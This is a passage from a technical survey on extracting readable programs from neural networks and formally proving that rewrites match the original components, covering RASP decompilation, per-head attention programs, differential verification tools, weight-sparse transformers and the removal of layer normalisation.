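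Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the transformers rather than to the method. They think a model that breaks down on longer inputs has probably learned a collection of heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. One of their experiments partly supports this. They took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and required the simplified model to match the original only on short inputs. Three of the six could then be simplified, but the other three still could not, so erratic behaviour on long inputs does not fully explain their failures.

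The five languages in the third row are harder to explain this way, because their models did handle longer inputs. All five models depended on nonlinear layer normalisation. One was trained on brackets nested up to three deep. The models for depths two, four and twelve yielded programs, so a short program for depth three exists, but the depth-three model failed when Huang and colleagues made its normalisation linear. Another of the five languages is known to be beyond C-RASP, the dialect that theorists use to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. The model still did well on it, perhaps because the test strings were not hard enough.

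The link between handling longer inputs and being decompilable is also weaker among models retrained from different random starts. Of ten models trained on one version of the majority task, none handled longer inputs, but the method decompiled two. For strings with no repeated pair, all ten models handled longer inputs, but the method decompiled only seven. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned.

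Successful decompilation can also lose accuracy. The sorting model was correct on at least 97.8% of inputs in every length range, but its finished program sorts only 90% of lists correctly. Each model in these experiments learned only one artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

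### Guessing a program for each attention head

Hayes and colleagues pursue a narrower goal in existing language models. Their programs reproduce only a head's attention pattern, the table of weights that determines how much each position draws on every other. The head's value-output side, which determines what information it moves, remains neural.

They record a head's attention patterns on short children's stories, keep the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights, and list those in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, then writes a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a complete attention pattern. The model can revise the function once, after seeing the sentences on which the function did best and worst. The functions can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammar parsers are trained models, so some of the "readable" programs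 may depend on another learned system.

The project covered BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. These four models have 1,664 heads in total, and the final library has one program for each head. Writing the library took fewer than 4,000 attempts and cost about $150.

A program's score is the intersection over union of its attention pattern and the head's, which measures how much they overlap. Each pair of positions has two weights, one from the program and one from the head. The score is the sum of the smaller weights divided by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if a head gives three positions the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first, the smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.54.

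Each row of weights adds up to 1, so if the program puts a fraction d of the attention in the wrong place, the score is (1 − d)/(1 + d). A score of 0.7 means that about 18% of the attention is misplaced.

| Model | Program written for the head | Best program in the library |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.28 | 0.67 |

These averages come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives higher figures for the best programs, 0.69 and 0.74, without explaining the difference. It gives 0.79 for Llama-3B. BERT, whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, was the hardest to fit.

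The best program for a head was almost never the one written for it. For 99.9% of heads in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fit better. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also means that the language model was often poor at explaining the head it was given, and that much of the final score comes from searching a large library. Many of the good matches are simple. In GPT-2, a substantial share of heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, and a program that does the same scores well on all of them.

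### Replacing heads, and deleting them

A high overlap does not prove that a program preserves the parts of a head that affect the model's output, since the head's smallest weights might matter most. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity on the children's stories by 16% in the best case.

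This result needs a comparison, because removing many attention heads may barely affect a model. Hayes and colleagues ran two. In one, they deleted the same heads in the same order by setting their contributions to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did, at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference between the two until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads that come first in this order attend mostly to the first token and contribute almost nothing.

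In the other comparison, each head received a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after only 5% to 10% of the heads had changed. Wrong attention is much worse than none, because the head copies the wrong information into the residual stream. So the programs capture something the model needs, even if that is sometimes just a position the head can attend to without doing harm.

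On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models kept most of their accuracy with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced by programs. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. The results don't support that conclusion for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, because deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Up to that point, accuracy on these questions doesn't show whether the programs reproduce what the heads do. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, although they come from the same kind of story that the programs were written to fit.

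The programs also compute attention from the text alone, whereas a real head computes it from the residual stream. If an engineer edits an earlier layer, the head's attention may change but the program's will not, so a program that fit the original model may not fit the edited one.

### Where exactness is lost

Another way to get an exact program is to design the model for it. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, modified transformers trained so that they can be converted into readable, discrete code. According to Huang and colleagues, each head's output goes into its own slot instead of being added to a shared stream, which keeps the routes separate from the start. Hayes and colleagues call such approaches formally precise but point out that they need a restricted architecture or training from scratch. These approaches therefore cannot explain a model already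 trained in the ordinary way.

| Method | Models | What the code replaces | How closely it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D-RASP translation | GPT-2-style, with linear normalisation | The whole model | Exactly, by a theorem |
| Shortened D-RASP program | Small models trained on one task | The whole model | At least 90% of sampled inputs before library substitution |
| Python programs for heads | Existing language models | The attention patterns of single heads | Measured overlap, with no guarantee |
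| Transformer Programs | Models trained for conversion | The whole model | Exactly, by design |

In decompilation, the theorem guarantees exactness only for the long program. When that program is simplified, the linear normalisation, the closed gates, the retrained MLP functions and the library entries can each change an output. Head programs are guesses from the start, so they have no exact version. Somani later combined program heads with proofs, but in a model he had altered for the purpose.

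An exact starting point is still useful because it would let someone bound the effect of some deletions. Suppose a deleted select line never added or subtracted more than 0.01 from any attention score. Deleting it would then change each attention weight by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 2%. For a line that compares tokens, the largest entry in its matrix limits the change in score for every possible text. Huang and colleagues do not calculate such limits. Limits would be much harder to find for the linear normalisation, where the size of the error depends on everything in the stream.

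## Proving that a rewrite matches the original

Huang and colleagues accepted an extracted program if it matched the model on 90% of sampled inputs, but this test doesn't show whether the two match on other inputs. To cover a whole domain, a researcher can give a verifier the component and its rewrite and have it search for an input on which they disagree.

### The query for each kind of match

N is the original component and R is the rewrite. The verifier searches the domain for an input x that satisfies the condition in the right-hand column. If no such input exists (the query is UNSAT), the claim is true on the whole domain.

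| Claim | What counts as a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | N(x) and R(x) are different |
| Equivalence within a tolerance ε | N(x) and R(x) differ by more than ε |
| Same-decision equivalence | N scores answer k highest, but R scores some other answer above k |

If a component has several outputs, a tolerance also requires a way to measure the distance between the original's outputs and the rewrite's. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) gives the queries for three distances: the sum of the absolute differences, the Euclidean distance and the largest absolute difference. The Euclidean distance is the most awkward for a solver because it squares the variables, while the other two only require the same kind of case split as a ReLU.

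Exact equivalence is the right requirement when outputs are discrete, as in an automaton, or when the rewrite only rearranges the arithmetic, because any difference is then a mistake. Equivalence within a tolerance suits a component in the middle of a model, because later layers use its output values. Same-decision equivalence suits the end of a classifier, where only the top answer matters. The choice can change the result. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) found pairs of networks that passed one of the tolerance and same-decision tests but failed the other.

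A weaker claim allows exceptions. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, reconstruct a hidden network's weights by querying it, and call the copy (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if it is within ε of the original on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The small network f from the earlier examples matches the maximum to within 0.039 on all but 1/3,200 of inputs. For one digit classifier with about 100,000 weights, Carlini et al. report an error of at most 2^−26.4 on all but a billionth of inputs and about three times that in the worst case. Random sampling can support this kind of claim, but the claim doesn't protect against an adversary who finds one of the exceptions.

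### How hard the comparison is

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a tolerance claim has a counterexample is NP-complete, as it is for a property of a single network. Comparing two networks is at least as hard as verifying one, because we can check whether a network N ever exceeds a value c by comparing ReLU(N(x) − c + ε) with a rewrite that always returns 0. The two differ by more than ε exactly when N(x) exceeds c.

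Teuber and colleagues proved that same-decision equivalence is equally hard. A counterexample to a same-decision claim needs one score to be strictly higher than another, so they first had to show that the single-network problem stays NP-complete when all its inequalities are strict.

These results are about arbitrary pairs of networks. A rewrite usually resembles its original, and a verifier can take advantage of that.

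### Why separate bounds fail

The maximum of two numbers can be written as a network with the same layout as f:

f(x1, x2) = 0.98 ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Suppose again that both inputs range from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds f between −1 and 2.96 and g between −1 and 3. Subtracting these ranges bounds f − g between −1 − 3 = −4 and 2.96 + 1 = 3.96, although the two networks never differ by more than 0.04.

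| Method | Bounds on f − g |
|---|---|
| Intervals for each network | −4 to 3.96 |
| Perfect bounds for each network | −2 to 2 |
| Straight-line bounds on the two networks combined | −2 to 1.98 |
| Intervals for the difference itself | −0.04 to 0 |

Bounding each network's output separately doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input, even if those bounds are exact. The siamese encoding gives both networks the same input variables, but CROWN still bounds the two copies of ReLU(x1 − x2) independently, so one copy can take its upper linear bound while the other takes its lower one.

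Splitting the square into smaller ones helps, but slowly. On a square of side s, the output of f varies by s, so separate bounds can't prove a tolerance smaller than s. Proving a tolerance of 0.05 this way would take at least 1,600 squares, and far more pieces for an image, which has hundreds of inputs instead of two. A tolerance of 0.04 can't be proved this way however small the squares are, because the true difference at (1, −1) is already 0.04 and any variation within the square adds to it.

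The last row of the table can be checked with one line of arithmetic. The hidden neurons are identical in both networks, so the outputs differ only by −0.02 ReLU(x1 − x2). The ReLU is between 0 and 2, so the networks are equivalent within 0.04. They are not equivalent within 0.03, because their outputs differ by 0.04 at (1, −1).

### Following the difference through the layers

Differential verification applies this arithmetic to networks of any depth. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced it in *ReluDiff* (2020) and reduced its approximation error in *NeuroDiff* (2020). The verifier bounds the difference between each neuron in the original and the neuron in the same position in the rewrite, one layer at a time.

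Let x be a value entering a layer of the original, y the matching value in the rewrite, and Δ = x − y. If the layers compute w1 x + b1 and w2 y + b2, the new difference is

(w1 x + b1) − (w2 y + b2) = w1 Δ + (w1 − w2) y + (b1 − b2).

The layer multiplies the old difference by the original's weights, then adds a new difference that depends on how much its weights and biases changed. If the weights barely changed, the new difference is small, however large x and y are.

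A ReLU leaves the difference between two neurons' inputs, x − y, unchanged if both neurons are on and reduces it to 0 if both are off. In every case, ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) lies between 0 and x − y, so a ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge or reverse it.

f and g receive the same inputs, so Δ starts at 0. Their hidden weights are also the same, so Δ is still 0 after the ReLUs. The output layer multiplies this 0 by the weights of f and adds (0.98 − 1) ReLU(x1 − x2).

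The bounds depend heavily on how the neurons of f and g are paired. Swapping ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2) in the list of g's hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, but the verifier then subtracts unrelated neurons, and the interval bounds on f − g widen from [−0.04, 0] to [−3, 2.96].

### Differential zonotopes

Intervals forget which input caused a value to be high or low. Paulsen and colleagues therefore bounded each difference by linear functions of the input, and Teuber and colleagues use zonotopes, which write every value as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols. Each symbol can be anything between −1 and 1. For the square, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so x1 − x2 = e1 − e2. The neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) could be on or off, so its value needs an approximation with a new symbol for the error:

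ReLU(x1 − x2) = 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.5 + 0.5e3.

The range of such an expression is its constant plus or minus the sum of the multipliers' absolute values. Here that is 0.5 ± 1.5, or −1 to 2.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, keeps one zonotope for each network and another for the difference, all sharing the same symbols. It starts the difference at 0 and updates it with the rules above. Each ReLU in a pair may be always on, always off or undecided, which gives nine combinations, and only three need an extra approximation of the difference. For f and g, subtracting the two networks' zonotopes bounds the difference between −2.02 and 2, while the difference zonotope bounds it between −0.04 and 0.02. The upper limit of 0.02 is slightly too high because the approximation allows ReLU outputs as low as −1, but the bounds still prove that the networks agree within the tolerance of 0.04.

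If the bounds are too wide, VeryDiff halves the input region and analyses each half. It never splits on the sign of a neuron, so it is not guaranteed to reach an answer. The two networks must have the same number of layers, though a narrower layer can be padded with zeros.

In the experiments, the second network was made by pruning the first, which means deleting parts of it to make it smaller or faster. In some cases, the pruned network was then trained further.

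| Networks | VeryDiff's proofs | Other tool's proofs | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) | 517 |
| Aircraft advisories | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) | 43 |
| Handwritten digits | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) | 4.5 |

All four rows are tolerance claims. The comparison with NeuroDiff has separate rows because NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property. The speed-ups are calculated only from problems that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues warn that the speed-up of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on those problems refining bounds for individual neurons.

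α,β-CROWN was better at refuting false claims about the digit networks, with 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62. It attacks the networks directly before it tries to prove anything, so an engineer who doesn't yet know whether a rewrite is correct has a reason to run both tools. VeryDiff's advantage in proofs may also shrink as the weights of the two networks move apart. A pruned network is a very close relative of its original, much closer than most readable programs are.

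### Agreement where the original is confident

Tracking the difference did not help with same-decision equivalence, and it made VeryDiff slower. Suppose the original scores answer k above answer j, and the verifier has proved that the rewrite's margin between them is at most 2 lower than the original's. The query only requires the original's margin to be at least 0, so the rewrite's margin could be −2, and the proof fails. A tighter bound would replace 2 with a smaller number, but the proof works only if that number is 0. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every differential method, whatever kind of bound it uses.

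The claim is also usually false on a large domain. If pruning moves the boundary between two classes even slightly, the original and pruned networks classify every input between the old and new boundaries differently.

Teuber and colleagues therefore ask for agreement only where the original is confident, meaning that softmax gives its top answer a probability of at least δ. Every other answer then has a probability of at most 1 − δ. Softmax probabilities are proportional to exponentials of the scores, so

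score of k − score of j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. A rewrite whose margin is at most 2 lower must still rank k highest, so the proof succeeds.

With two possible answers, this inequality is the same as a confidence of δ. With ten it is looser, since an answer that scores 2.2 above each of the other nine has a probability of only 0.5. The verifier then has to prove agreement on more inputs than the claim requires, so a successful proof still establishes the claim, but some proofs fail unnecessarily.

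The tests used small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive. The input domains were boxes measured in standard deviations of the input data, much larger than the usual small regions around single examples. VeryDiff proved 77 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the problems both solved, VeryDiff was typically 325 times faster. Some of the guarantees are very limited, because for three of the networks neither tool could prove agreement below a confidence of 0.9999999.

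This kind of claim relies on the original's confidence being justified, which is reasonable when the purpose is to copy a trusted network. It is less useful for studying a component's mistakes, because the rewrite may behave differently on the low-confidence inputs where those mistakes are likely to be.

### Two inputs and one network

When an engineer replaces several parts of a model, the later parts receive slightly altered inputs. A proof about the whole model must therefore bound how much a component's output can change when its input changes, anywhere in the domain. This is called global robustness. The composition theorem for transformer blocks used Lipschitz constants for this, but the resulting bounds were far too large to be useful.

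Verifying global robustness means comparing two runs of one network on nearby inputs, so the methods for tracking differences carry over with few changes. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) extend VeryDiff to prove that two nearby inputs get the same class whenever the network is confident about both. They checked the core of the soundness proof in Isabelle. The previous method handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons, and theirs handles one layer of 500 or six layers of 50.

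*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the splitting step instead. Its tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference Δ between a neuron's two values, whereas ordinary branch and bound splits on the sign of one neuron. For example, if Δ ranges from −1 to 1 before a ReLU, straight-line bounds over the whole range allow the difference after the ReLU to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 at Δ = 0, although it must be 0 there. Treating Δ ≤ 0 and Δ ≥ 0 as separate cases removes this error, because the lines 0 and Δ are valid bounds in each case.

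Splitting on Δ always leaves some error, because at Δ = 1 the difference after the ReLU can still be anything from 0 to 1, depending on whether the neurons are on. SABRE is therefore incomplete. On 817 problems involving aircraft advisories, digits, photographs and traffic signs, it still solved more than methods that split on individual neurons, and it was faster. These problems all concern global robustness, but the same split should in principle work for two different networks on one input.

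### When the rewrite is a program

Extraction methods usually produce code, and a solver can compare code with a network only after someone translates both into constraints.

- A branch such as "if c then y = a, else y = b" becomes (c and y = a) or (not c and y = b), which has the same form as the encoding of a ReLU.
- A lookup table becomes one such case for every entry.
- A loop has to be copied out once for every pass it might make, up to a chosen limit.

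If the solver checks only a fixed number of copies of a loop, its proof covers only strings up to that length. For example, it could compare the two-state automaton with the recurrent network for parity whose weight is 1.9 instead of 2. With 29 copies of the loop, the solver would prove that the two agree. With 30 copies, it would return a string of thirty ones as a counterexample. A proof for strings of every length needs induction.

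How the program is translated also determines whether a verifier can track differences. The expression max(x1, x2) has no hidden neurons to pair with those of f, and the comparison worked only because g computes the maximum with the same layout as f. The translation should therefore copy the component's layout wherever possible.

The result of an equivalence check can also depend on the number format. *EquivFusion* (2026) describes a tool that compares a specification written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, with the logic gates of a chip meant to compute the same thing. The solver proved that the two were equivalent with 8-bit outputs but found that they were not with 32-bit outputs. Different results can look the same when only the low bits are kept. For example, 300 and 44 have the same last eight bits.

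### Surrogates for components a solver cannot encode

Attention and layer normalisation are often too complicated to translate, so Somani uses a surrogate, a small ReLU network trained to make the same choices as the circuit. The proof has to show that the surrogate agrees with the circuit on every input in a bounded domain, and that the program agrees with the surrogate on that domain. If both hold, the program makes the same choices as the circuit there. For tolerance claims the errors add up, so if the surrogate is within 0.01 of the circuit and the program is within 0.02 of the surrogate, the proof only establishes that the program is within 0.03 of the circuit.

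Somani tried this on two circuits from weight-sparse transformers, one for closing quotation marks and one for counting brackets. A search assembled candidate programs from a small set of parts, such as counters, on-off switches and tests for particular tokens. Both programs fitted all the examples in their datasets. The solver proved the bracket program equivalent to its surrogate on the whole bounded domain, but it found the three-token counterexample described earlier for the quote program. The surrogate and the circuit agreed on that input, so the error was in the program, not the surrogate.

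These proofs may not have needed a surrogate. Checking the surrogate against the circuit on every input of a finite domain requires running the circuit on all of those inputs, so one could run the program on them too and compare its outputs with the circuit's directly. A surrogate would be more useful on a continuous domain, but proving that it matches the circuit there would require reasoning about the component that was too hard to encode.

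### Repairing a program with counterexamples

The researcher can also use a counterexample to correct the program. They run the original component on it, add the result to the list of examples, and search for a new program that fits the longer list. The solver then checks the new program. The loop ends when the solver finds no more disagreements or when no program in the chosen family fits all the examples. If the family is finite, the loop must end, because each counterexample rules out at least one program. L* refines its automata in the same way, but with an equivalence test that can accept a wrong automaton.

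Take f again, with a required tolerance of 0.03, and suppose the family consists of programs of the form

x2 + a · max(x1 − x2, 0).

The search starts with a = 1, which makes the program compute the maximum of x1 and x2. The solver returns the counterexample (1, −1), where f is 0.96. A program in this family returns 2a − 1 there, so a must lie between 0.965 and 0.995. If the search picks 0.99, the new program differs from f by 0.01 max(x1 − x2, 0), which is at most 0.02, and the solver proves the claim. One counterexample was enough because the family has only one unknown.

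A repair can also require a new idea. When the string of thirty ones refutes the parity program, no choice of two-state automaton will fix it. The program needs a counter:

| Ones read so far | Output |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 29 | 1 if the number is odd, otherwise 0 |
| 29 or more | 1 |

This matches the network with weight 1.9 on strings of every length. It also describes the network's fault well, and is much easier to read than the equivalent 30-state automaton. If the fault were less regular, each round might add another special case, until the program was as hard to read as the weights.

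Somani proposes, as future work, using counterexamples to suggest new tests or variables for the programming language. He also takes the failure of his quote program to rule out the whole family of programs he searched. That follows only if no other program in the family fits both the original examples and the counterexample, which another round of the loop would test.

### Rewrite rules for two implementations of a large model

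None of these methods has been used to compare whole language models. A different approach works on whole models, but it only checks that two pieces of software run the same model correctly. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains readable reference versions of many models, and vLLM contains faster versions. The two load the same weights but often arrange the computation differently, and a mistake in either can change the outputs without causing a crash.

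Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, present a tool called EMERGE that compares the two versions piece by piece. It places both in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal, and then works as follows:

1. It matches the inputs and weights of the two versions, allowing for differences in storage, such as a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged.
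2. It merges any two operations that are the same and have equal inputs.
3. It runs both versions and looks for unmerged values that come out nearly equal.
4. For each such pair, it proposes a general rule that would explain the match, and checks the rule.
5. If the rule passes, it merges the pair and returns to the second step.

The versions count as equivalent once their final outputs are in the same group. Transformers may cut a table into pieces 512 columns wide where vLLM cuts it into three equal pieces. These are the same operation only if the table has 1,536 columns, so the rule that equates them includes that condition.

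EMERGE reported equivalence for correct pairs from five model families, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. These models are far larger than any network in the other experiments. The results are not complete proofs, because an SMT solver proved only 64 of the 86 rules EMERGE used across the five models. The other 22, mostly about attention and other operations that run as a single opaque routine, passed random tests but were not proved. If one of those rules is wrong, every merge that depends on it is wrong too, although Zhan and colleagues saw no such case.

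EMERGE also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 that nobody had reported. In one of the unreported bugs, both libraries silently ignored a GPT-2 setting for scaling attention when they used certain fast attention routines. EMERGE can only check code that runs, and two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that the test inputs never triggered.

The method depends on the two versions having similar structure. EMERGE can propose a rule for two values only if both can be computed from the same set of already matched values. Two implementations of one model share hundreds of intermediate results, so each rule spans only a few operations and is easy to check.

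The network f and the program x2 + 0.98 max(x1 − x2, 0) also share enough intermediate results for two rules to prove them exactly equal. One rule replaces ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) with x2, and the other replaces ReLU(x1 − x2) with max(x1 − x2, 0). The program max(x1, x2) shares only its inputs with f, so the only possible rule would replace all of f with max(x1, x2), and the two are not exactly equal. Rules of this kind also can't allow for a tolerance unless someone tracks how the errors add up.

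A program extracted from a transformer often has the same problem. The bracket program from Huang and colleagues compares shares of symbols, as the model does, so it might have some intermediate values to match. But a programmer would more naturally write a counter that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. If the model never computes that count, a tool like EMERGE would have no intermediate values to match.

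## Replacing part of a network with a verified program

The comparisons so far used the original component as trained. An engineer who controls the model can first change it to make its parts easier to read and to encode for a solver. Somani did this with a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. He altered its attention, activation function and normalisation, replaced attention heads with short programs, and proved four properties of the resulting circuit. His proofs apply only to the altered model, so it matters how much each change reduces the model's performance.

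### Training with most weights set to zero

The most drastic change is to train a new model to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share of weights they kept, down to about one in a thousand for the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream.

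To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

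The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP computes a "quote detector", which is positive at either kind of opening quotation mark, and a "quote type", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key to attend to the opening mark, and copies the quote type to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over the text so far. A long list dilutes this average, so the model should close long nested lists incorrectly. The full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

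Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says he accepts the downside of having to train a special model because the circuits are so clean. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

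A small, readable circuit can still misdescribe the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the same pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue sentences containing a male name with "is" and sentences containing a female name with "when".

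In another of Drori's tests, the model chose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. He pruned the model using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. On those sentences, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender gives the same answer. Many of the pruned circuits followed that rule, although the original model did not.

Layer normalisation was part of the problem. Deleting nodes shrinks the model's final vector, and the last normalisation scales it back up, so the few remaining nodes have more influence than they had in the full model. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, he needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

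### Removing layer normalisation

Normalisation was also hard to verify, as in the earlier example of a stream with entries t and −t, where t lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose we divide by a fixed number, say 0.05, instead of the standard deviation. The first entry becomes t/0.05, which a verifier can immediately bound between −2 and 2. The operation is now linear, so an engineer can fold it into the next weight matrix.

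This changes what the model computes, so the model needs further training. Normalisation turned most values of t into something close to 1 or −1, whereas t/0.05 preserves their differences in size. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the normalisations from GPT-2 models one at a time. For each one, they fixed the divisor at its current average, then trained the model for a while before moving on to the next. They also added a penalty that kept the standard deviation similar across positions in the text. Removing every normalisation at once damaged the model irreparably.

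| Model | Loss after the same training with normalisation | Loss without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 |

These losses are for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The altered models are overconfident, and on a broader collection the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.4 to 130 because of very large errors on a tiny share of the text. However, removing normalisation eliminates the error in a common estimate of a head's direct effect on a logit. The estimate treats the final normalisation as fixed, and in the original GPT-2 Small its average error was about half the size of the true effect.

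In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) explain why the last normalisation is the hardest to remove. Once the right token has the highest logit, doubling the final vector doubles that token's lead over the others and lowers the loss, so training keeps lengthening the vector. Normalisation prevents this by cancelling any change in length. In story-writing models of up to 30 million parameters, they faded out every normalisation except the last, and the loss rose by at most about 1.5%. To remove the last one too, they added a penalty that keeps the vector near a target length.

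Somani removed all 25 normalisations from his model over 5,000 training steps, and its loss rose by only 0.0087. He had earlier trained models with BandNorm, a normalisation he built from linear pieces. BandNorm caused the "unknown" results described at the start. For a matching small model without normalisation, his verifier proved all the same robustness claims.

### Sparsemax attention

Softmax is awkward for a solver because it uses exponentials. Sparsemax is a piecewise linear alternative. It subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, that number is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Once we know which sparsemax weights are zero, the others depend linearly on the scores.

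Somani also replaced the smooth GELU function in the MLPs with LeakyReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant.

| Model | Loss on OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained in the same way, unmodified | 3.134 |
| With sparsemax | 3.197 |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 |
| The same model after normalisation removal | 3.206 |
| With BandNorm only | 3.318 |

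Sparsemax solves only part of the problem, because an attention head still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. In a model 768 numbers wide, these products made the circuits too hard to encode.

### Four properties of a circuit

Somani's specification has four parts, all relative to a declared list of prompts and two candidate answers:

- **Functional equivalence:** on every prompt, the circuit chooses the same candidate as a reference program.
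- **Invariance:** prompts that differ only in ways declared irrelevant lead to the same choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for every edge in the circuit, there is a prompt on which setting that edge's contribution to zero changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every entry of the circuit's final vector changes by up to ε.

Without a final normalisation, a short formula settles robustness. Let m be the chosen token's lead over its rival, and let d be the difference between the two lists of weights that turn the final vector into their logits. Adding a disturbance η to the vector changes the lead by d · η. If no entry of η is larger than ε in size, the lead can fall by at most ε(|d_1| + |d_2| + …). The choice is therefore safe whenever ε is smaller than

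m / (|d_1| + |d_2| + …),

which is called the certified radius. If the lead is 0.08 and d is (3, −1), for example, the radius is 0.08/4 = 0.02.

Somani first proved all four properties on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, for two tasks: closing a quote, and choosing a square or curly closing bracket to match the opening one. He then tried both tasks on the GPT-2-sized model.

### The search for a small exact circuit

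The larger model was trained on ordinary text, so Somani had to find which parts did each task. He seemed to find exact circuits in an early attempt, but its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 prompts repeated eight times. He then ran three stricter rounds, each time choosing the circuits using every prompt seen so far and testing them once on new prompts.

| Round | Prompts for choosing | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
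|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The circuit that scored perfectly on brackets in round C included all 144 attention heads. It had 158 nodes, the same number as the model's heads, 12 MLPs, embedding and output combined, so it hardly counts as a localised explanation. The quote circuit stayed small, with 17 edges, but it missed one prompt.

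Its perfect scores in the earlier rounds were weaker evidence than they seemed, because a circuit that is wrong on one prompt in 512 would still score perfectly on a test of 256 prompts about 61% of the time.

Both tasks require the model to find an opening symbol and copy its type, so Somani attributes the difference to how training spread each behaviour through the model rather than to task difficulty.

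### Installing programs in place of heads

After round C, Somani stopped trying to find an exact circuit that would pass on unseen prompts. He instead fixed the domain to the 1,280 prompts from that round, half with single quotes and half with double quotes, and set out to build a circuit that was exact on those prompts.

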